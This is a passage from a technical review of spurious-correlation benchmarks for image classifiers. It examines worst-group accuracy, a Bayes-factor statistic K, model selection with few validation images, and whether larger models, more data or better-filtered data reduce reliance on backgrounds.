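| Wrong labels | Errors concentrated in a few species, on every background | Correct the test labels and rescore the same network |
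| Traces of pasting | Accuracy falls even when the new background is of the same type | Compare a swap within one type of background with a swap between types |
| Unlabelled second cue | Accuracy varies within the group, depending on the second cue | Exchange each cue separately and keep the rest of the image |
| Chance | The worst group changes between image samples or training runs | Repeat the test with new images and new training runs |

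## Whether the benchmarks agree with one another

A method can raise worst-group accuracy on one dataset by correcting for a rare class and on another by weakening a misleading cue. The score may therefore measure different things on different benchmarks, and the best method on one may be a poor choice for another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined this in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, using 22 training methods and eleven datasets, two of them text datasets.

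### First on Waterbirds, second worst on NICO++

They took worst-group scores that Yang and colleagues had published and calculated how strongly the methods' scores correlated between each pair of datasets. The correlation was only mild between Waterbirds and CelebA. It was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++, which contains photographs of 60 kinds of object, plant and animal in six settings such as grass or dim light. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on balanced data, had the highest score on Waterbirds and the second lowest on NICO++.

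A single method can change these correlations a lot. Across the 19 methods with published scores on both Waterbirds and CelebA, the correlation is about 0.38. MMD, which trains the network to produce similarly distributed features for different groups, came fifth on Waterbirds with 83.9% but last on CelebA with 24.4%, 38 points below ERM. Without MMD, the correlation rises to about 0.70, so the two benchmarks agree fairly well on the other 18 methods.

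The reversal on NICO++ also depends on whether the methods have group labels, as they did in the runs that produced it. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison without these labels, so methods such as DFR balanced the classes instead of the groups. DFR then came first on both datasets, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++.

Chance probably plays a large part in the results on NICO++. The dataset has 360 groups, most with 50 test images. In the runs with group labels, at least 13 methods, including ERM, had worst-group accuracies between 36.7% and 42.7%, a difference of three images in a group of 50. In the runs without group labels, some methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% every time, which is impossible with 50 images. The worst group must therefore sometimes be a different size, and is probably much smaller. Bell and colleagues argue that similar scores don't explain the disagreement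 between benchmarks, because the methods' scores vary about as much on NICO++ as on Waterbirds. But a few images in a very small group could produce much of that variation.

The two datasets also pose different problems, so some disagreement is to be expected. In Yang and colleagues' classification, Waterbirds has a spurious correlation and NICO++ doesn't. NICO++ has rare classes, rare settings and some groups with no training images, which rebalancing can't help.

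The best method can change even on one dataset. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of images, did best on Waterbirds, with 87.0%.

### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

1. **Ordinary training must fail.** They measure the standard deviation of an ERM network's accuracy across groups. It is 12.7 points on Waterbirds and 23.6 on CelebA.
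2. **Methods must receive different scores.** Here they use the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods, which is 5.3 points on Waterbirds and 13.9 on CelebA.
3. **Similar benchmarks must rank methods alike.** For each benchmark, they plot its correlation with every other benchmark against how different the two are, and fit a line. Agreement should fall as the difference grows.

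Testing the third requirement takes a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues define a statistic, $K$, that depends on what a network learns. They don't use the strength of the association between cue and label because it ignores how easy the cue and the label are to learn. If the backgrounds in Waterbirds were pure noise, the labels "land" and "water" would still match the type of bird 95% of the time, but no network could use the backgrounds to predict the bird.

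### How K works

$K$ compares two networks with the same architecture, one trained with ERM and the other with a loss that weights each image by the size of the training set divided by the size of its group. On Waterbirds, this weighting makes a waterbird on land count 62 times as much as a landbird on land, so relying on the background leads to a high loss.

Both networks then classify the test images $X$ of the worst group, whose correct labels are $Y$. Bayes' rule shows how far these labels should shift our belief from one model to the other:

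$$\frac{P(M_{\mathrm{RW}}\mid X,Y)}{P(M_{\mathrm{ERM}}\mid X,Y)}=\frac{P(Y\mid X,M_{\mathrm{RW}})}{P(Y\mid X,M_{\mathrm{ERM}})}\cdot\frac{P(M_{\mathrm{RW}})}{P(M_{\mathrm{ERM}})}$$

The first factor on the right is the Bayes factor, and $K$ is its logarithm. A network judges each image separately, so the likelihood of all the labels is the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct ones. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

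$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,M_{\mathrm{RW}})}{P(Y\mid X,M_{\mathrm{ERM}})}=\sum_i\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{RW}}(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_{\mathrm{ERM}}(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

The reported values are so small that they are presumably averages per image, so the example below also divides by the number of images. It uses three waterbirds on land:

| Bird | Probability of "waterbird", ERM | Probability of "waterbird", reweighted | Log ratio |
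|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| Duck | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Albatross | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| **Average ($K$)** | | | **1.06** |

ERM gets one bird right and the reweighted network gets all three. If ERM had given the gull a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.10, its accuracy would be the same, but $K$ would rise to 2.59. $K$ therefore depends on both the number of mistakes and their confidence.

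Bell and colleagues checked $K$ on altered datasets. It rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA. Adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds or replacing them with plain grey lowered it, and adding noise to the birds raised it. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds they built with urban and rural backgrounds, had the same $K$ as the original. A set of animal and plant pictures grouped by continent had a $K$ of only 0.22. $K$ should be low for this set, because a simple classifier couldn't tell the Asian pictures from the European ones.

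The table sets $K$ beside Cramér's V, a measure of association that Yang and colleagues report for some of the datasets. It runs from 0 (label and cue unrelated) to 1 (perfectly linked). The third column is $e^K$, the factor by which reweighting raises the typical probability of the correct label in the worst group:

| Dataset | $K$ | $e^K$ | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 10.9 | 0.31 |
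| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 3.9 | 0.03 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 3.7 | 0.87 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 2.2 | – |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 1.0 | – |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

### What K assumes

A high $K$ does not always come from a spurious correlation, because reweighting can help in ways other than discouraging use of the cue. In CheXpert, the task is to say whether an X-ray shows an abnormality, and the groups combine that label with the patient's race and gender. Race and gender are almost unrelated to the label, yet $K$ is slightly higher than on Waterbirds.

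The likely reason is that one class is rare, since weighting by group size also corrects for class imbalance. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, sampling the two classes equally often, without any group labels, raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert from 41.7% to 74.3%. Class imbalance may also explain part of CelebA's high value, because blond faces are rare in that dataset.

A low $K$ is also ambiguous. Once a network fits every training image, reweighting the images has little effect, so $K$ could be near zero even if the network relied heavily on a misleading cue. Bell and colleagues also computed $K$ with group DRO in place of reweighting, and the two versions had a correlation of 0.97. This suggests that the choice of method matters little, but the ambiguity remains because group DRO also stops working once a network fits every training image.

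$K$ also requires accurate group labels, and it isn't comparable between different architectures, such as an image network and a text network.

These doubts also apply to the third requirement, because $K$ determines which benchmarks should agree. Waterbirds and Citybirds do best on it, with a slope of 0.41 each, but each has a near-copy among the benchmarks it should agree with.

Bell and colleagues suggest calculating $K$ for a new dataset, finding the benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that did best there. They compared this with picking the method that had the best average over all benchmarks, or over the valid ones only. The results are weak evidence for matching on $K$. The closest benchmark gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets, but its lead was less than half a point on three of those five, and on MetaShift it scored almost 8 points lower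 than the valid average. Mean worst-group accuracy over all eight datasets was 71.8% with the closest benchmark, 72.3% with the valid average and 71.5% with the average over all benchmarks.

Several methods, including group DRO and two simple ones that sample or weight the groups equally, did well on most datasets. A developer who can't tell which benchmark resembles their problem could reasonably start with one of these.

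### Why ImageNet-9 fails as a group benchmark

ImageNet-9 fails all three requirements. The standard deviation is 0.65 points across groups for ERM and 2.2 points across methods, and the benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks barely depends on $K$.

The way Yang and colleagues adapted the dataset explains most of this. They trained networks on the original photographs and tested them on Mixed-Rand, where each object has a random background. They had no labels for the backgrounds, so they used the nine classes as the groups. Every class in Mixed-Rand contains a mixture of backgrounds, so a network that relied on backgrounds would lose accuracy in all nine. Accuracy in the worst class would mostly reflect how hard that kind of object is to recognise.

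The nine classes are also the same size in training, so any method that weights classes by their size gives every image the same weight and is equivalent to ERM. Two such methods got exactly the same scores as ERM in Yang and colleagues' tables, with 81.0% in the worst class. Equal class sizes also make the two networks used to compute $K$ train in the same way, so $K$ has to be about zero whether or not backgrounds mislead the network.

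Yang and colleagues report an average of 88.4% for ERM. With a worst class at 81.0%, the standard deviation across nine equal classes must be at least 2.6 points, so Bell and colleagues' 0.65 must come from a different calculation. But even 2.6 would be the lowest value among their datasets, so the conclusion is the same.

None of this counts against the background gap. Xiao and colleagues know which class each new background comes from, and their measure doesn't require a minority group in the training data or a ranking of training methods. It can reveal that a network relies on backgrounds even when comparing only its results across the nine classes would show nothing unusual.

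### Two validation images per group

Delzer and Bender compared methods under harsher conditions in their 2026 reproducibility study. They used five image datasets, four of them in two versions with different patterns of correlation. Each of those eight versions has 800 training images, with only 8 in each minority group, and 200 validation images, with only 2 in each minority group. They left the fifth, a small medical dataset called Follicles, unchanged.

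They first trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset with ERM, then tried to correct it with five methods. Two were DFR and group DRO. The others build on techniques for explaining a network's decisions:

- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the cue, and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.
- **CFKD** edits images until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the true label has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label. (Jung and colleagues' method for CelebA has almost the same name but works differently.)

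These are the worst-group accuracies, using the version of each dataset in which both classes have a minority group:

| Task | Misleading cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (CelebA) | Opacity of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
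| Blond hair (CelebA) | Gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (Camelyon17) | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Three methods each come first on at least one task. By the study's main measure, the plain average of the four group accuracies, CFKD was best on six of the nine dataset versions. CFKD had an advantage because its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on data with equal groups. Bender also helped develop CFKD. DFR was at a disadvantage because it normally uses held-out images but here had to reuse training images. The network already classified most of these perfectly, so there was little left to correct.

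It was hard to choose between settings for any method that relied on the validation groups. With only two validation images in each minority group, a minority group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one answer in such a group moves the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A network that is right half the time in both minority groups has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four of their validation images right. If a developer tries 20 such networks and their results are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets all four right.

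Delzer and Bender found that, on one version of the blond-hair task, applying P-ClArC after the network's first layer scored best on the validation images, but applying it after the sixth scored best on the test images. Methods with many settings, such as RR-ClArC, were the most vulnerable to this mismatch. Group DRO had few settings to tune and gave steadier results.

They also tried to replace the true group labels with automatic ones by clustering heatmaps of what the network relied on. This produced usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. On the blond-hair task, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender.

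### Group labels hidden in model selection

Some methods, such as JTT, don't use group labels in training, and papers often describe them as needing none. But developers still have to choose the settings and when to stop training. If they choose by worst-group accuracy on validation images, every one of those images needs a group label. A developer may train dozens of networks, some of which happen to rely less on the cue, and use the group labels to decide which ones to keep.

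Yang and colleagues' results for JTT on CelebA suggest how much the way of picking a network matters. JTT scored 70.0% when they picked the network by worst-group accuracy and 48.3% when they picked it without group labels. The 70.0% is a best case because they picked that network using the test set. The published scores that Bell and colleagues correlated come from the same best-case setting.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a substitute that needs only class labels. They saved networks throughout training and measured how many points of worst-group accuracy each selection rule lost compared with the best possible choice:

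| Network chosen by | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 1.9 | 10.2 |
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

Worst-class accuracy does surprisingly well. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this is partly because the group that usually does worst belongs to the rarer class. A network that misclassifies many waterbirds on land or blond men therefore also tends to score badly on waterbirds or blond people as a whole. The balanced Waterbirds validation set also helps, but its makers had to know the backgrounds to balance it.

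*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) addresses a different weakness of selection. When there are many groups, one unusually hard group can determine the score, so the paper recommends using the three worst groups instead of one. This almost always led to better results with eight classes and eight visual styles, but it still requires a group label for every validation image.

Worst-class accuracy can fail completely as a way to choose a model when the classes are equally common and the validation set has the same correlation as the training set. In the hypothetical test set of 10,000 birds described at the start, the background-only rule is right for 95% of both waterbirds and landbirds, and the object-only rule is right for 90% of both. A developer choosing by worst-class accuracy would therefore keep the background-only rule, which gets every minority image wrong.

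## Whether higher ImageNet accuracy and larger models reduce reliance on backgrounds

The methods compared so far were designed to reduce models' reliance on a misleading cue. Developers would need them less if ordinary improvements to models had the same effect. Models can improve in at least four ways: higher ImageNet accuracy, more parameters, more training images, or stricter filtering of training images. These tend to change together, so most comparisons of old and new models can't show which one matters, though a few hold some of them fixed.

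### Higher ImageNet accuracy

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues plotted networks' ImageNet accuracy against their accuracy on each version of ImageNet-9. More accurate networks tended to do better on every version, including those that show only a background, and they tended to have smaller background gaps. From the least accurate to the most accurate of the five ImageNet-trained networks they list, ImageNet accuracy rises from 67.9% to 80.0% and accuracy on backgrounds alone from 15.7% to 20.6%, while the background gap falls from 13.6 to 7.8 points.

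More accurate networks are thus better at using backgrounds to classify images, yet backgrounds mislead them less often. Both can be true because these networks also recognise objects better. In the additive model used for UrbanCars, a higher score for the car makes the background less likely to change the answer, even if the background's score stays the same.

The trend is loose, though. EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 are only 0.4 points apart on ImageNet, yet their gaps are 11.9 and 6.0 points.

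In *How Far Is Too Far?*, BEiT and ConvNeXt, two fairly recent model families, most often named the missing object from its background. CLIP and older convolutional networks did so least often. But all 35 models lost accuracy as the background became less related to the object. The paper's fitted curves imply that, from the most related backgrounds to the least, the odds of a correct answer fall by about a quarter for the least affected model and by a little over a third for the most affected.

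Lower reliance on backgrounds may also raise accuracy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, trained a ResNet-50 with randomly replaced backgrounds, using the 8,781 training images that had object outlines. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0%.

### Points, ratios and effective robustness

The accuracy gap in percentage points tends to shrink as accuracy rises, regardless of how the model uses backgrounds. A model that gets 90% of mismatched images right cannot have a gap of more than 10 points. An alternative is the error ratio, the error rate on mismatched images divided by the error rate on matched ones, but it tends to grow with accuracy. A model that gets half the matched images wrong cannot have a ratio above 2, while a very accurate model easily can.

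Suppose that the evidence for the right answer varies from image to image along a bell curve, and that a mismatched background always lowers it by half a standard deviation. Two models with this same weakness would score as follows:

| Accuracy, matched | Accuracy, mismatched | Gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51% | 19 points | 1.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 12 points | 2.2 |

The more accurate model looks more robust by one measure and less robust by the other. A third measure is the size of the shift in standard deviations, calculated from the two accuracies. This calculation assumes that the bell-curve model is right, but that model fitted the UrbanCars results only roughly.

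The table compares weak and strong models on all three measures. The ratios and shifts were calculated for this report from the accuracies published by Xiao and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, who built CounterAnimal. "Matched" means same-class backgrounds on ImageNet-9 and the easy group on CounterAnimal.

| Benchmark and training | Model | Matched | Mismatched | Gap | Error ratio | Shift |
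|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, trained on ImageNet | MobileNet-v3 | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 1.45 | 0.36 |
| | DPN-92 | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 1.53 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet-9, trained on nine classes | AlexNet | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 | 1.92 | 0.61 |
| | VGG16 | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 | 2.44 | 0.57 |
| CounterAnimal, trained on ImageNet | AlexNet | 59.6% | 39.2% | 20.3 | 1.50 | 0.52 |
| | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.70 | 0.34 |
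| CounterAnimal, CLIP trained on LAION-2B | ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.75 | 0.54 |
| | ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.85 | 0.42 |

In all four pairs, the gap falls by 40% or more, the shift falls by 6% to 35%, and the error ratio rises. The stronger models therefore make far fewer errors because of a mismatch, which is what matters to most users. The evidence that they give backgrounds less weight relative to objects is weaker. On CounterAnimal, all three measures also include the effects of other factors that make the hard photographs difficult, and these may account for more than half of the drop.

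The choice of measure can even reverse the ranking of two models. ImageNet-E uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to edit photographs of animals. With random backgrounds, zero-shot CLIP's accuracy fell 20.1 points from 80.0%, and a ResNet-50's fell 13.3 points from 92.7%. CLIP lost more points, but its errors doubled while the ResNet-50's nearly tripled. Their shifts are almost equal, at 0.59 and 0.63.

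*Effective robustness* deals with the problem by comparing a model with others of similar accuracy. It is the model's accuracy on the hard images minus the accuracy that a trend line, $\beta$, predicts from its score on the easy ones:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f)=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{hard}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{easy}}(f)\big)$$

The result depends on which reference models the line is fitted to. Wang and colleagues fitted one line to CLIP models and another to ImageNet-trained ones. They conclude that larger CLIP models have higher effective robustness, but that more training data doesn't bring the same improvement.

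### More parameters

Among CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures, the drop on CounterAnimal mostly shrinks with size:

| Model, smallest to largest | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

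Higher accuracy predicts most or all of this reduction in the drop. A line fitted to the 15 ImageNet-trained models rises by 1.5 points on the hard group for each point on the easy group, or by 1.7 points without AlexNet, which is much weaker than the rest. Easy-group accuracy rises by 14.4 points from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14, so the two fits predict that the drop will shrink by 7 to 10 points. It shrinks by 9.4. The largest CLIP model therefore has about the same effective robustness, relative to ImageNet-trained models, as the smallest in the table. This is weaker evidence that size helps than Wang and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

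When a larger model isn't more accurate, its drop may not be smaller. The ImageNet-trained ViT-L/16 scores 83.7% on the easy group and drops by 11.1 points, while the smaller ViT-B/16 scores 85.0% and drops by 10.0. In six of the seven same-family pairs in ImageNet-E, the larger network lost less accuracy on random backgrounds. The exception was ResNet, where going from 50 to 101 layers increased the drop slightly, from 13.3 to 13.6 points. Size by itself seems to help Swin, whose larger network was slightly less accurate on the original photographs but dropped by 8.3 points instead of 9.3.

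On ImageNet-OOC1k, the small, base and large versions of one vision transformer lost 14.2, 8.8 and 9.4 points between the nearest and farthest backgrounds. These figures are averages over distance scales built from other classifiers. The loss shrank from the small model to the base model, but not from base to large.

The size of the patches into which a transformer divides the picture can matter as much as the number of parameters. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same number of parameters, but the first uses patches 32 pixels wide and the second uses patches 16 pixels wide. The finer patches go with a smaller loss in each of these comparisons:

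| Test | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOC1k, trained on ImageNet | 14.0 | 8.8 |
| CounterAnimal, trained on ImageNet | 15.5 | 10.0 |
| CounterAnimal, OpenAI's CLIP | 23.5 | 16.5 |

This complicates the comparison of CLIP models, because the step from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 also makes the patches slightly smaller. The patch size is constant from ViT-L/14 upwards, but the drop still shrinks from 16.0 to 10.6 points.

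COVAR, in which an image editor placed objects in 20 settings, is less favourable to larger models. Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models, most of them versions of CLIP and the rest from the related SigLIP family. For the three trained on LAION-2B, accuracy on the new backgrounds rose only from 59.7% (ViT-L/14) to 60.2% (ViT-H/14) and 61.6% (ViT-bigG/14). The share of errors attributed to the background was 16.9%, 16.4% and 17.8% respectively. Multiplying each share by the error rate gives 6.8%, 6.5% and 6.8% of all pictures, so the larger models made about as many errors of this kind. But the attribution method probably misses most of the background's effect, and it could miss more in some models than in others.

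Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked inside CLIP instead. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses CLIP's summary of an image as a combination of a few active components out of 30,000.
2. For each ImageNet class, they measured how much each component normally contributes to the match between a picture and the class name.
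3. They searched for pictures of *other* things that matched the class name well, and flagged components that contributed over three standard deviations more than normal.
4. They inspected the flagged components by hand and collected the pictures as test cases.

This produced more than 200 test cases, 57 of them spurious visual correlations, including some from an earlier catalogue. Most of the others came from language, as with the two meanings of "crane". Larger CLIP models were better at scoring true pictures of a class above misleading ones, but even the largest still failed in some cases.

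Two features of the test favour the larger models. Dreyer and colleagues found the failures using ViT-B/16, so the test consists partly of pictures that one of the smaller models was already known to get wrong. The largest model, ViT-H/14, was also trained on different data. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 were trained on the same data, so differences in training data don't affect the comparison between those two.

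More parameters can also do harm when the training set contains a strong spurious correlation, as they did in the memorization experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA.

### More data and better-filtered data

On ImageNet-9, the evidence on the amount of training data was mixed. CounterAnimal allows a comparison for CLIP, because Wang and colleagues tested the same two designs trained on five collections. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are the strictly filtered ones. The error ratios are again own calculations:

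| Training data | ViT-B/16, easy | Drop | Error ratio | ViT-L/14, easy | Drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 73.1% | 20.9 | 1.78 | 80.9% | 17.6 | 1.92 |
| LAION-2B | 73.2% | 20.0 | 1.75 | 82.2% | 16.0 | 1.90 |
| OpenAI's collection | 73.1% | 16.5 | 1.61 | 85.4% | 15.1 | 2.03 |
| DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 16.1 | 1.82 | 89.3% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| DFN-2B | 85.0% | 14.4 | 1.96 | 90.8% | 10.2 | 2.11 |

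The first three ViT-B/16 models have nearly the same accuracy on the easy group, so the choice of measure doesn't matter for them. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, about five times as much data, reduces the drop by only 0.9 points. OpenAI's collection, which is much smaller than LAION-2B, gives a drop 3.5 points lower. The content of the pictures therefore seems to matter more than their number. Some of OpenAI's advantage may come from the benchmark itself, though, because the easy and hard groups were chosen using a model trained on LAION-400M.

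Training on filtered data reduces the accuracy drop, measured in points, for both designs. Most of this reduction accompanies higher accuracy. ViT-B/16's easy-group accuracy is 11.9 points higher with DFN-2B than with LAION-2B. The ImageNet line predicts that a gain of this size would shrink the drop by 6 to 8 points, and the drop shrinks by 5.6. The clearest exception is ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, whose drop shrinks by 6.6 points, compared with the 3 to 5 that the line predicts.

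Agarwal and colleagues credit curated data with reducing background reliance on COVAR, but their results are mixed. The last column is an own calculation, the error rate multiplied by the share in the column before it:

| Model | Training data | Accuracy | Share of errors attributed to background | Such errors, as a share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |
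| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 59.1% | 15.7% | 6.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| SigLIP 2, SO/14 | WebLI | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |

With ViT-L/14, the two filtered collections have the lowest rates of background-driven errors, by a small margin, but with ViT-B/32, the filtered collection has the higher rate. The two ViT-B/32 models also differ in input resolution, and their large patches make the importance maps coarse, so regions marked as important may extend into the background. SigLIP 2 has the highest accuracy in the table and one of the highest rates of background-driven errors, so higher accuracy does not always mean less reliance on backgrounds.

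### Progress on one shortcut but not another

Some methods reduce a network's reliance on one misleading cue but not on others. In ImageNet-E, Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted in random artistic styles to discourage reliance on texture. It was more accurate than the ordinary version on images with blur, noise and similar damage. But it lost 13.6 points on random backgrounds, compared with 13.3 for the ordinary version, and it did worse on small objects.

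A ResNet-50 trained with many standard augmentations lost only 10.4 points of accuracy on random backgrounds. For this architecture, better training reduced the drop more than doubling the number of layers did. Training against adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause errors, increased the drop to 15.3 points and also lowered accuracy on the original photographs.

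Further training can also raise accuracy much more than robustness. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy on the original ImageNet-E photographs from 80.0% to 93.7%, but random backgrounds still lowered its accuracy by 18.2 points, compared with 20.1 before fine-tuning. Of the 16 models in the main comparison, only CLIP without fine-tuning had a larger drop.

Dreyer and colleagues also found that simple classifiers trained on CLIP's image features were more vulnerable to spurious correlations than CLIP's usual matching of pictures with class names, although both used the same image network. They trained one such classifier to recognise melanoma, using features from a version of CLIP made for skin images. Adding red to the pictures lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had learned to treat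 redness as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. Randomly varying the features along the direction associated with redness during training cut the drop in accuracy on melanomas from about 21 points to 5.

### Newer chat models

The SpurLens results for Qwen, described earlier, are the closest thing to a comparison between generations of models that answer questions about pictures. Qwen3.5 depended less than Qwen2-VL on the strongest cue in everyday scenes, but more on the strongest cue for ImageNet classes.

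On the harder pictures used to test PURGE, Qwen3.5-9B scored only about a point higher in the worst group than Qwen3-VL-8B. Successive Qwen models differ in design, size and training data, so neither comparison can isolate the effect of any one of these. But the results suggest that newer chat models don't necessarily rely less on backgrounds.
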